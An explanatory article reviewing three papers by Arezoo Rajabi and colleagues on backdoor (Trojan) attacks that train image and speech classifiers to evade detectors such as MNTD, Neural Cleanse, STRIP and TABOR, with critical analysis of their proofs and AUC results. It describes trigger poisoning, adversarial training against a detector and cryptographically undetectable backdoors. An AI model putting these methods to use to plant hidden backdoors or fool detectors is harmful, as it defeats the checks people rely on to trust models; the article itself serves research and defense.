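# Arezoo Rajabi's research on backdoor attacks that adapt to Trojan detectors

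## Trojaned models, their detectors, and what the attacker is assumed to know

In a backdoor attack, also called a Trojan attack, someone who controls the training of a machine-learning model gives the model a hidden response. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger, the model returns the output the attacker wants. Such a model is called Trojaned or backdoored. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor because their inputs do not contain the trigger, so researchers have built detectors that examine a finished model for other signs of tampering.

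Between 2022 and 2024, Arezoo Rajabi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, wrote three papers about an attacker who knows which kind of detector the recipient of a model will use and trains the model to evade it. They call this attacker an adaptive adversary and argue, using proofs and experiments, that it succeeds. How well this result applies to real defenses depends heavily on what they assume the attacker knows and the defender can see.

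### A backdoor in a digit classifier

The standard demonstration uses MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. An attacker takes some of the training images, adds a small white square to the bottom right corner of each, changes their labels to 4, and returns them to the training set. The network is then trained in the usual way. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the label, and every image with the square is labeled 4, so the network learns to associate the square with 4 while also learning the shapes of the digits. Afterwards it classifies a clean 7 correctly but classifies a 7 with the square as a 4.

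In a modification attack, the altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t, where x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern, and the mask m equals 1 on the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. In a blending attack, the attacker instead mixes a faint pattern into the whole input.

A backdoor can do very little damage to a network's normal performance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored traffic-sign network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

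Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. If the tester adds the trigger to every test image, including those already in the target class, a clean ten-class model will have an attack success rate of about 10%, so that is the baseline for comparison.

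A detector typically gives each model a suspicion score, and the defender must choose a threshold above which to reject a model. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random Trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 0 means that the detector ranks every clean model as more suspicious than every Trojaned one. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and separate the two groups perfectly.

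### How the four detectors decide

Rajabi and colleagues mainly targeted Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which learns from examples to distinguish Trojaned models from clean ones by their outputs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 Trojaned example networks, called shadow models, for each task, giving the Trojaned ones triggers of random shape, position and target label. They fed every shadow model the same ten probe inputs and joined its outputs into one vector, [f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀)], which has 100 numbers for a ten-class task. A second network, the meta-classifier, learned to tell the clean vectors from the Trojaned ones. The probes start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the meta-classifier to separate the two groups as well as possible. Testing a new model then takes ten queries and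 only black-box access, meaning no access to the model's internals. The average AUC exceeded 97% across tasks that ranged from images and speech to electricity use and film reviews.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. For each label, it uses optimization to search for the smallest patch that pushes images of all other classes into that label. Every label in a clean model needs a fairly large patch, but the target label in a Trojaned model needs one no bigger than the trigger. The method therefore flags a label whose patch is abnormally small compared with the others. It relies on most labels being free of backdoors, since otherwise the small patch would not stand out.

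*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines inputs while the model is in use. It overlays various other images on each incoming image and measures how much the predicted class varies. The overlays scatter the predictions for a normal image, but an image with a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label, so low entropy (little randomness) in the predictions is a sign of a trigger. To judge a whole model this way, Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over many inputs.

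Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that Neural Cleanse almost completely failed when they varied the trigger's size, shape and location. Their refinement, *TABOR*, still searches for a patch but adds penalty terms that steer the search toward plausible triggers, then scores the quality of each candidate to reduce false alarms.

### Rajabi and the three papers

Rajabi's CV lists a 2021 doctorate in computer science from Oregon State University, a postdoctoral position at the University of Washington from March 2021 to December 2022, and then a job as a machine-learning specialist at Wells Fargo, held alongside an adjunct post at the university. As a postdoc, Rajabi worked on both attacks and defenses. Rajabi also helped organize the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, in 2022 and 2023.

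In March 2022, Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran released *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*. They trained a Trojaned digit classifier to imitate a clean one and to fool a detector modeled on MNTD, which they spell MTND. In July, Sahabandu, Rajabi and four colleagues released a second paper. *Game of Trojans: A Submodular Byzantine Approach* treats the contest between attacker and detector as a two-player game and adds a method for poisoning as few training images as possible. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists both papers only as preprints, and Rajabi's *My Publications* page lists the July paper as under review.

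*Game of Trojans: Adaptive Adversaries Against Output-based Trojaned-Model Detectors* (Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues, February 2024) extends the attack to more datasets and to all four detectors. dblp lists Rajabi as the third of seven authors. The same authors presented the work at the security conference ASIA CCS that July as *POSTER: Game of Trojans*, a three-page paper they describe as work in progress.

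Xiaojun Xu and Bo Li, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, were also the first and last authors on the MNTD paper. Li co-wrote the July 2022 paper too. Because people who built MNTD helped try to defeat it, a faulty copy of the detector is a less likely explanation for the results.

### The all-to-all attack

In the digit example above, the model assigns every triggered image to a single label. In an all-to-all attack, it assigns triggered images from each class to a different wrong class, usually by the rule g(i) = (i + 1) mod C, where i is the true class and C is the number of classes. With ten digits, the model classifies a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 9 as a 0.

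This change removes what some detectors look for. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that drives all images to one label, but no such patch exists here because the trigger turns only the 3s into 4s. STRIP probably does poorly because the prediction for a triggered image still depends on the underlying digit, so overlaying other images makes the prediction vary about as much as it would for a clean image. Against all-to-all backdoors, Xu and colleagues measured AUCs for Neural Cleanse of 0.51 on MNIST and 0.52 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. STRIP reached 0.63 on MNIST and no more than 0.5 on CIFAR-10. MNTD stayed above 0.98, even though its shadow models had contained only single-target backdoors.

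This kind of attack was not new when Rajabi and colleagues presented it as new in their March 2022 paper. Gu and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on the same shifting rule in 2017 and called it an "all-to-all attack". Their network gave the shifted label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. Rajabi and colleagues call theirs a "multi-target backdoor attack", in which one trigger leads to different labels depending on the true class, and list it first among their contributions. The MNTD paper, which they cite as the defense to beat, describes the 2017 experiment.

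Rajabi and colleagues tested the same rule, (i + 1) mod C, on MNIST, with a 4-by-4 square at an arbitrary position instead of a mark in the corner. Their written definition is broader and allows any mapping from a true class to a different one. But Gu and colleagues had already allowed the attacker's label to be any function of the input, and gave swapping two labels as an example. The group uses the established name in its 2024 paper. These details don't affect the main argument, because the model gets past MNTD through training against the detector, not through the relabeling rule.

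### The three threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what information and resources the defender has. The group revised its threat model from paper to paper.

| | Rajabi and colleagues, March 2022 | Sahabandu and colleagues, July 2022 | Sahabandu and colleagues, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | The attacker, who shares it through an online platform or builds it into a device | An untrustworthy third party to whom the user sends training data | The attacker, who downloads a network and retrains it on public data |
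| What the defender can see | The model's outputs; the defender also has the attacker's training data | The model's outputs; the user may also have an independent test set | The model's outputs, by the authors' account |
| What the attacker knows about the detector and its probe inputs | Not spelled out; the attack takes the type of detector and the mean and spread of its random probes as given | The type of detector, and the mean and standard deviation of the probes | The detection process and the detector's parameters; the attack also takes the probe distribution as given |
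| Whether the detector may retrain | Yes, in alternation with the Trojaned model | Yes, in alternation with the Trojaned model | Yes, and some tests let it retrain last |
| What counts as success | The detector does no better than a coin toss | Outputs that the detector cannot tell from a clean model's, with high accuracy on clean and triggered inputs | Evasion, high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate |

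The July 2022 paper also covers a simpler setting, in which the detector stays fixed and the attacker can poison only a fraction of a public dataset. The paper uses this setting to work out how small that fraction can be.

A supplier of pretrained models fits much of this description. Training a large network is expensive, so many users outsource the training or download a finished network and adapt it. Gu and colleagues described both routes in 2017. In their outsourcing scenario, the user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights, and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. The supplier controls everything before that check. Unseen by the customer, a dishonest supplier can choose the data, alter the training objective, and build a private copy of any published detector to practice against. For MNTD, the supplier can build that copy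 from the code Xu and colleagues published.

The restriction to outputs is harder to justify for this supplier, because a customer who downloads a network usually has its weights too and can inspect its inner layers. The restriction better suits a model that runs behind an online service or inside a locked device. In the July 2022 paper, Sahabandu and colleagues acknowledge that access to intermediate layers could improve detection, and they leave its effect on their attack as an open question. The 2024 paper describes all four detectors as "output-based" and presents the need for only black-box access as an advantage of such methods, but that label is imprecise. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained network, and Xu and colleagues list Neural Cleanse among the methods that need access to a model's internals.

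The 2022 detector is also weaker than MNTD because it cannot detect patterns that appear only across several outputs. It classifies each output separately, an approach Sahabandu and colleagues call "instance-based", whereas MNTD classifies a model from its outputs on all the probes together. However, the March 2022 defender has the same training data as the attacker, while MNTD's defender has only a separate clean set equal in size to 2% of the training data.

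The assumption that most favors the attacker is that they know the probes. A supplier can download a published detector, but the customer can choose new probe inputs after the model arrives without disclosing how. The MNTD paper had already considered an attacker with full knowledge of the meta-classifier and its tuned probes, and found that a model trained against them could always evade the basic version. It then tested a version that gave the meta-classifier random parameters, unknown to the attacker, and tuned new probes to match. Against an attacker who knew the procedure but not the random values, this version's AUC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack. The July 2022 paper lists an attacker with limited information about the probes as a subject for future research.

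In all three papers, the attacker can privately alternate between updating the Trojaned model and updating a practice detector. Once the supplier delivers the model, its weights are fixed, but the customer can still train a new detector against that type of attack. The 2024 paper accounts for this by reporting separate AUCs for the detector from the round before the attacker's final update and for a detector retrained after it. The second AUC better reflects the position of a customer who has studied the attack and has the model.

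## The mathematical argument that a detector can be defeated

In July 2022, Sahabandu and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the evasion that Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran had observed in experiments that March. They argued that the attacker always wins the two-player game against the detector. The 2024 paper keeps the game and its proof almost unchanged.

### The contest as a game

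The detector h receives a model's output z on a random probe input and reports h(z), the probability that a clean model produced it. Let q_C be the distribution of the clean model's outputs over the random probes, and q_T the distribution of the Trojaned model's outputs. The detector chooses its weights to maximize the following sum, and the attacker chooses the Trojaned model's weights to minimize it:

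average of log(1 − h(z_T)) + average of log h(z_C) + L_trigger + L_clean

Here z_T and z_C are random outputs from q_T and q_C. The first term is high when the detector gives Trojaned outputs a low probability of being clean, so the detector is trained to raise it and the attacker tries to lower it. The second term is high when the detector recognizes clean outputs, and the attacker cannot influence it. L_trigger measures how far the model's answers on triggered inputs are from the attacker's labels, and L_clean measures how far its answers on ordinary inputs are from the true labels. The detector cannot affect these last two terms, which the attacker wants to keep low to get a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy.

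The first two terms come from generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images and other data. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network, the generator, to turn random noise into imitations of real data, while a second, the discriminator, learned to tell the imitations from the real data. In the Trojan game, the Trojaned model is the generator and the clean model's outputs are the real data. Unlike an ordinary generator, the Trojaned model also has to keep the two accuracy terms low. The July 2022 paper uses the words "generator" and "discriminator" for its players and cites the 2014 work, while the 2024 paper repeats the proof without the citation.

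Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, had already trained a backdoored model against a discriminator. Their discriminator was trained to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones using a hidden layer of a single model instead of its outputs. The model's objective was its usual classification loss minus a multiple of the discriminator's loss, so training favored weights that classified well and made the discriminator less accurate. One defense removes training images that leave an unusual statistical signature in the hidden layer and retrains the model. In a CIFAR-10 network, this cut the attack success rate to 1.5% for an ordinary backdoor, but the rate stayed at 97.3% for the adversarially trained one. They wrote that they expected the hidden-layer distributions of triggered and clean inputs to converge during training, but they did not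 prove it. Neither *Game of Trojans* paper cites their work.

### The best detector and the attacker's best reply

Suppose first that the Trojaned model does not change. For each possible output z, the detector's choice of h(z) adds q_T(z)·log(1 − h(z)) + q_C(z)·log h(z) to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives q_C(z)/h(z) = q_T(z)/(1 − h(z)), so the best report is

h(z) = q_C(z) / (q_C(z) + q_T(z)).

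This is the probability that the model is clean, given the output z, if clean and Trojaned models are equally common.

With this detector, the two detection terms add up to −log 4 + KL(q_T, m) + KL(q_C, m), where m is the average of q_T and q_C. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The detection terms therefore reach their minimum, −log 4, exactly when q_T = q_C. The Trojan papers omit the constant −log 4, which does not affect where the minimum lies. Sahabandu and colleagues' main proposition follows from this result and states that Trojaned and clean models have identical output distributions at the optimal solution of the whole game.

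To see what the detector gains from a mismatch, suppose a model can give only two outputs, A and B, on a random probe.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from a clean model (q_C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability from a Trojaned model (q_T) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best detector's reported probability that the model is clean | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The detector treats A as the more suspicious output. Its AUC from one probe is the probability that it ranks a random Trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. The Trojaned model gives A and the clean one gives B with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the detector then ranks them correctly. They give the same output with probability 0.5, so the AUC is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The detection terms add up to about −1.285, still above the minimum of about −1.386, so the attacker can gain by moving q_T closer to (0.5,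 0.5). If the two distributions become equal, the detector reports 0.5 for both outputs, every comparison is a tie, and the AUC is 0.5.

An imperfect match is much easier to detect with more probes. If the outputs on different probes are independent, the detector can count the As. Ten probes raise the AUC in this example from 0.65 to about 0.92. If q_T is (0.55, 0.45), one probe gives an AUC of 0.525, but 1,000 probes give about 0.99.

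Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) state the general limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. If the clean and backdoored cases are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored distributions of all the samples taken together. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their samples are training data, but the formula also applies to probe outputs. In the example above, the lowest error rate falls from 35% with one probe to about 15% with ten. Real clean networks differ from one another, which makes tiny deviations harder to use as evidence of a backdoor than in the example. Still, an attacker whose match is only approximate is relying on the customer not to send many probes.

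### Gaps in the proof

The proof minimizes only the detection terms. The July 2022 version drops the accuracy terms at the minimization step. In the 2024 version, Sahabandu and colleagues keep them, note that they involve ordinary data while the detection terms involve random probes, and draw the conclusion from the detection terms. But the attacker's part of every term depends on the same weights, so a change that improves one term can worsen another. A sum may not reach its minimum where one of its parts does. For example, θ² is smallest at θ = 0, but θ² + (θ − 1)² is smallest at θ = 1/2. Similarly, the attacker's best compromise could leave q_T somewhat different from q_C to make the backdoor more reliable.

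The proposition holds under the added assumption that some single setting of the weights minimizes the detection terms and both accuracy terms at once. Every optimum of the game must then also minimize all of them, which requires q_T = q_C. The assumption is plausible because random noise almost never looks like a handwritten digit with a white square on it, so a function can match the clean model's output on noise, classify ordinary digits correctly, and still misclassify triggered ones. The proof does not show that a network of a given size can represent such a function.

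The attacker also has to find those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence for their own game only for the case where both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update improves the generator's distribution directly. They acknowledged that real training adjusts weights instead and lacks this guarantee. A later tutorial on the method, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), gives a similar condition, that both players are updated "directly in function space". The 2024 Trojan paper claims "convergence guarantees" in its introduction and describes the weights its algorithm returns as optimal, but it contains no proof that training reaches optimal weights. In its experiments, detectors that retrained last mostly had AUCs well above 0.5, so the outputs still differed.

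Even a perfect match would give the attacker less than the July 2022 paper claims. Sahabandu and colleagues write that the adversary "wins the game with probability one" and always evades detection. They also compare the defeated detector to a fair coin, which is more accurate. A coin toss flags half of all Trojaned models, but it is useless to the customer because it also flags half of the clean ones.

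The proposition also assumes less information than a defender can have, because the detector in the game receives an output without the probe that produced it. Suppose a clean model outputs A on half of all noise images and B on the rest, and a Trojaned model outputs the opposite on every image. Both have the output distribution (0.5, 0.5), but anyone who knows the clean model's output on one image can tell them apart with a single query. Because MNTD's probes are fixed, it can learn what clean models tend to output on each, so equal overall distributions do not guarantee evasion. The theory also considers one clean and one Trojaned model, whereas the 2024 experiments use many of each.

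The result does not extend to the model's weights, its internal activations, or probes from a different distribution. It cannot hold for every probe, because a backdoored model must behave differently from a clean one on triggered inputs. In the 2024 paper, Sahabandu and colleagues nevertheless describe the solution as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and infer that no other defender could do better. This inference holds at most for defenders who rely on the same kind of outputs from the same kind of probes.

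### The argument from spare capacity

Sahabandu and colleagues argue that the conflicting aims can be reconciled because a large network, with its many adjustable parameters, has spare degrees of freedom. Earlier attacks used this freedom to add a backdoor without losing clean accuracy, and the researchers infer that an attacker can also use it to evade detection. They add that a detector typically has fewer parameters than the model it examines and so cannot keep up with the attacker's changes. The detector in the July 2022 experiments, for example, had one hidden layer of 20 units.

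The size of large networks makes the missing assumption more believable, but having many parameters does not prove that some setting of them meets all three aims. The earlier attacks the paper cites for this point demonstrate only two of the aims.

The point about small detectors weakens the case for the proposition, because the proof works only if the detector can compute the best report exactly. A small detector may fail while q_T and q_C still differ, and the customer could then train a larger one.

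The proof of another theorem in the 2024 paper, on choosing as few training samples as possible to poison, has a more basic problem because it takes as a condition the property it needs to establish. That property is diminishing returns in the attacker's total loss, meaning that an extra poisoned sample reduces the loss less when the poisoned set is already larger. If it holds, the paper's method for selecting samples has a performance guarantee. The evidence for it comes from experiments, in which the loss fell little further once the attacker had poisoned about 4% of samples in modification attacks and 6% in blending attacks.

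### Guarantees that rest on cryptography

A month after Rajabi's first paper, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) warned in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that experimental work without formal definitions can lead to "cat-and-mouse games" between attackers and defenders. They instead defined undetectability against every efficient detector, meaning any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no such algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one by querying it. It is white-box undetectable if none can do so even with a complete description of the network, including its weights. In both cases the defender can choose any probes after receiving the model.

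Their black-box construction adds a digital-signature check to an existing classifier. The classifier reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and it gives the attacker's answer only if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so nobody can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The guarantee requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. New probes, which the min-max proposition does not cover, therefore do not help the defender here. Reading the weights might help, since the construction does not hide the signature check.

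The white-box constructions apply only to a narrow class of networks, which have one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on clean data but draws those random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. For networks with cosine units, detecting the pattern would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, the pattern is undetectable if a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Both constructions depend on unproved hardness assumptions, but not on an adversarial training process reaching its optimum.

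Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network can hide a backdoor even from a white-box detector, which can read the network's weights, with unlimited computing power. The weights of their backdoored and honest models have nearly the same distribution. Because the weights determine every output, probing the models with chosen inputs doesn't help the detector either. The conditions are strict, however. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor is also of a different kind. For any input, it lets its owner find a distant second input that produces almost the same output. Honest models have such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions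 nobody can find them efficiently without the secret. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the 2022 cosine-network backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

Pichler and colleagues proved, without using cryptography, that no detector can work against every possible backdoor unless it has some information about the attacker or the data can take only a very small number of values. This holds even if the detector has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. The result does not rule out detectors that target particular kinds of attack, and MNTD's Trojaned shadow models are one way to supply the necessary information.

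None of these results shows that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, can respond reliably to a small patch and still evade a detector, so the evidence for those networks has to come from experiments.

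## What the experiments measured

In each paper, the group compared an ordinary Trojaned model, trained only on clean and triggered data, with an adaptive one that was also trained against a detector. If the two models are otherwise the same, the difference in their results is the effect of the adaptive training.

### Handwritten digits, March 2022

Rajabi and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers with an all-to-all backdoor. They first used knowledge distillation to train their adaptive model to reproduce a clean model's class probabilities on clean images. They then alternated between updating the adaptive model and updating a detector based on MNTD, which compared the clean and adaptive models' outputs on random noise.

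| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.3% | – | 100% (correctly judged clean) |
| Ordinary Trojaned | 91.92% | 81.06% | 96.3% |
| Trojaned, imitation stage only | 98.74% | 87.39% | 99.4% |
| Trojaned, both stages | 90.21% | 96.82% | 0% |

Distillation alone did not hide the backdoor, and the detection rate was 99.4%. This is probably because distillation matched the two models on pictures of digits, while the detector compares them on noise. In July 2022, Sahabandu and colleagues summarized the March result as showing that distillation could be enough to evade such detectors every time, which contradicts the measured detection rate.

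A detection rate of 0% is weak evidence by itself, because a detector that passes every model also scores 0%. The AUC is more informative, and it fell from 0.994 for the ordinary Trojaned model to 0.495 for the adaptive one, so changing the threshold would not have helped. Over 30 rounds of training, the detector could not reach a high detection rate on both the clean and the adaptive model after about round 20. The test did not show whether a detector that combined several outputs, as MNTD does, would have done better.

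The adaptive model also misclassified almost one clean digit in ten, while the clean model misclassified about one in 140. A customer with a modest test set would notice this error rate without a Trojan detector. Evading detection probably caused little of this loss of accuracy, since the ordinary Trojaned model was nearly as inaccurate. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put an all-to-all backdoor into an MNIST network with no loss of accuracy, so the March models look poorly trained.

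### Three image datasets, July 2022

Four months later, Sahabandu and colleagues tested a single-target backdoor, triggered by a 4-by-4 white square, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images of different types of land. They reported that the adaptive models evaded the detector 100% of the time on all three datasets. The ordinary Trojaned models never evaded it on MNIST or EuroSAT but always did on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is no evidence that adaptive training helps a backdoor evade detection.

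The researchers appear to have scored the detector that trained inside the game. They suggest that a detector tuned to the adaptive model may do badly against other Trojaned models, which makes sense as an explanation only if they scored the game-trained detector. Their diagram also shows the game producing a trained Trojaned model together with a trained detector. They define the adaptive model as one that can bypass "a trained game-based detector", and they describe no separate detector for the final test. In each round of their algorithm, the detector updates first and the Trojaned model second, so the attacker also made the final update.

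The detector assigned a probability of 0.5 to outputs from both clean and adaptive models, so it could not tell them apart, and the researchers counted this as evasion. This result fits the proof's prediction that the outputs would match, but a small detector could also produce it by missing a real difference. Training a new, larger detector on the finished model would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

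The adaptive model's largest drop in accuracy was on MNIST, where its clean accuracy was 95.36%, against 99.12% for a clean model. The gap on CIFAR-10 was under one percentage point, and on EuroSAT the adaptive model was more accurate than the clean one, at 86.46% against 86.09%. Attack success rates were between 94.9% and 97.1%.

### MNTD when each side moves last

The 2024 experiments gave the detector another turn to adapt. Sahabandu and colleagues tested against MNTD and trained many Trojaned and clean models instead of one of each, drawing the triggers at random as MNTD's developers had done. They kept MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, and SpeechCommand, which has one-second recordings of ten spoken commands. They ran one test with modification triggers and one with blending triggers on each dataset.

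After 20 rounds, Rajabi and colleagues scored the adaptive models with three versions of the MNTD detector: the original, the one from just before the attacker's final update, and one retrained after that update.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary Trojaned models, original MNTD | Adaptive models, original MNTD | Adaptive models, attacker moves last | Adaptive models, detector retrains last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
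| MNIST, modification | 0.998 | 0 | 0 | 0.623 |
| MNIST, blending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, modification | 0.978 | 0 | 0 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 0.966 | 0 | 0 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-100, modification | 0.986 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-100, blending | 0.938 | 0 | 0 | 0.866 |
| SpeechCommand, modification | 0.994 | 0.190 | 0.036 | 0.277 |
| SpeechCommand, blending | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.753 |

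All figures are AUCs. An AUC of zero means the attacker evaded the detector completely, because a customer who trusted its scores would accept every adaptive model before any clean one. But since the rankings were perfectly reversed, the customer could have separated the two groups by reversing the verdicts. Indistinguishable outputs would have given an AUC of about 0.5.

This detector scores the adaptive models as less suspicious than clean models because the attacker's objective keeps rewarding a lower suspicion score even after the score drops below that of a typical clean model.

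In all eight settings, the original MNTD's AUC fell from at least 0.94 to at most 0.19, which is strong evidence that an attacker who knows a fixed detector can control its score. Reversing the verdict would not work by itself as a defense, because the original MNTD still gives high suspicion scores to ordinary Trojaned models, and the customer does not know which kind of attacker to expect. A customer could reject models with abnormal scores in either direction, but an attacker who expected this could probably stop lowering the score once it reached the normal range.

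The evidence about retrained detectors is more mixed. When the detector was retrained after the attacker's last move, its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.88 in seven of the eight settings, above the 0.5 that the proof predicted. The outputs in most settings therefore still carried usable evidence of the backdoor, but the detector became less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with modification triggers, the share of pairs that it ranked wrongly rose from about 2% to 12%, and on MNIST it rose from 0.2% to 38%.

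These AUCs probably come from small samples. Almost all the values between 0 and 1 in the table are whole multiples of 1/1,024, as a comparison of 32 Trojaned models with 32 clean ones would produce. With samples that small, an AUC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the lowest MNIST result might be no better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 results are too high to be due to chance.

The eighth setting, SpeechCommand with modification triggers, gave an AUC of 0.28, which would become 0.72 if the customer reversed the detector's verdicts. A detector that had learned fully from the final models should not rank similar models backwards, so one round of retraining was most likely not enough.

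Sahabandu and colleagues emphasize the drop from the ordinary models' AUCs and conclude that the attack still hurts a defender who knows all about it. The numbers support this conclusion but not the paper's further claim of a Nash equilibrium, since one more turn raised the detector's AUC from 0 to at least 0.62 in seven settings. A customer might raise it further by training for longer, using a larger detector or choosing new probes.

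### Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR

In the 2024 paper, Sahabandu and colleagues also ran tests against three detectors that were not used in the adaptive training. For these tests, they switched the adaptive models to an all-to-all backdoor, citing the earlier finding that such detectors are not designed to catch this type. Each cell below gives the AUC for the ordinary Trojaned models, then for the adaptive all-to-all models.

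| Dataset and trigger | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, modification | 0.88 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.37 | 0.83 → 0.57 |
| MNIST, blending | 0.84 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.72 → 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, modification | 0.59 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.73 → 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.42 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, modification | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.74 → 0.41 | 0.68 → 0.54 |
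| CIFAR-100, blending | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.72 → 0.52 |
| SpeechCommand, modification | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.75 → 0.22 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| SpeechCommand, blending | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.37 | 0.91 → 0.67 |

The adaptive models in this comparison have all-to-all backdoors and extra training against MNTD. The ordinary models lack that training and also appear to have a different kind of backdoor, with a single target, since their MNTD scores are identical to those in the main experiment. To isolate the effect of the training, the group would have needed ordinary all-to-all models as a control.

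MNTD's developers had already run part of that control. In their tests, Neural Cleanse performed close to chance against ordinary all-to-all backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the switch to all-to-all alone can explain its decline on these datasets. STRIP did better on MNIST in those tests than against the adaptive backdoors, so the adaptive training may have had some effect, but the two experiments used different triggers. MNTD had separated ordinary all-to-all models from clean ones almost perfectly, but its AUC against the adaptive models was at most 0.06, so the adaptive training does explain its decline.

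Some of these detectors also performed poorly on ordinary Trojaned models, so their scores had little room to fall. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on those models in all four CIFAR settings, not far above guessing. TABOR's AUC on CIFAR-10 with blending triggers fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Reversing STRIP's verdicts on SpeechCommand with modification triggers would raise its AUC from 0.22 to 0.78, slightly better than its 0.75 on the ordinary models, so a low AUC again does not necessarily mean that a detector's output lacks information.

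It is also unclear whether the SpeechCommand models that escaped detection had a working backdoor, because the 2024 comparison lists no attack success rates for its all-to-all models. MNTD's developers had left speech out of their own all-to-all tests because the backdoor's success rate there was low.

The adaptive training targeted only MNTD, so the tests do not support Sahabandu and colleagues' broad conclusion that the attacker's success is "largely agnostic to the detection mechanism" or their suggestion that the method could work against future detectors. In the full paper, only MNTD's AUC fell to 0. In the 2024 poster, whose results they call preliminary, they write that the attacker can bypass all four detectors and obtain an AUC of 0 on the three image datasets.

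### The cost of evasion

In the main 2024 experiment, the adaptive models' loss of clean accuracy varied widely between datasets. On MNIST, their clean accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary Trojaned models'. The loss was at most 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, and 3.6 or 5.3 points on CIFAR-100, depending on the trigger type. On SpeechCommand, clean accuracy fell from about 83% to 75% with modification triggers and to 74% with blending triggers. The backdoor usually remained reliable, with attack success rates above 91% in seven of the eight settings. On CIFAR-10 with blending triggers, the rate fell from 96% to 89%.

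These losses suggest that the attacker's aims compete in practice, a possibility the proof leaves out. In July 2022, Sahabandu and colleagues had noted that settings favoring accuracy also make detection more likely. A customer who has trained a comparable clean model would probably notice an eight-point loss in accuracy, but one who relies on the supplier's figures might not.

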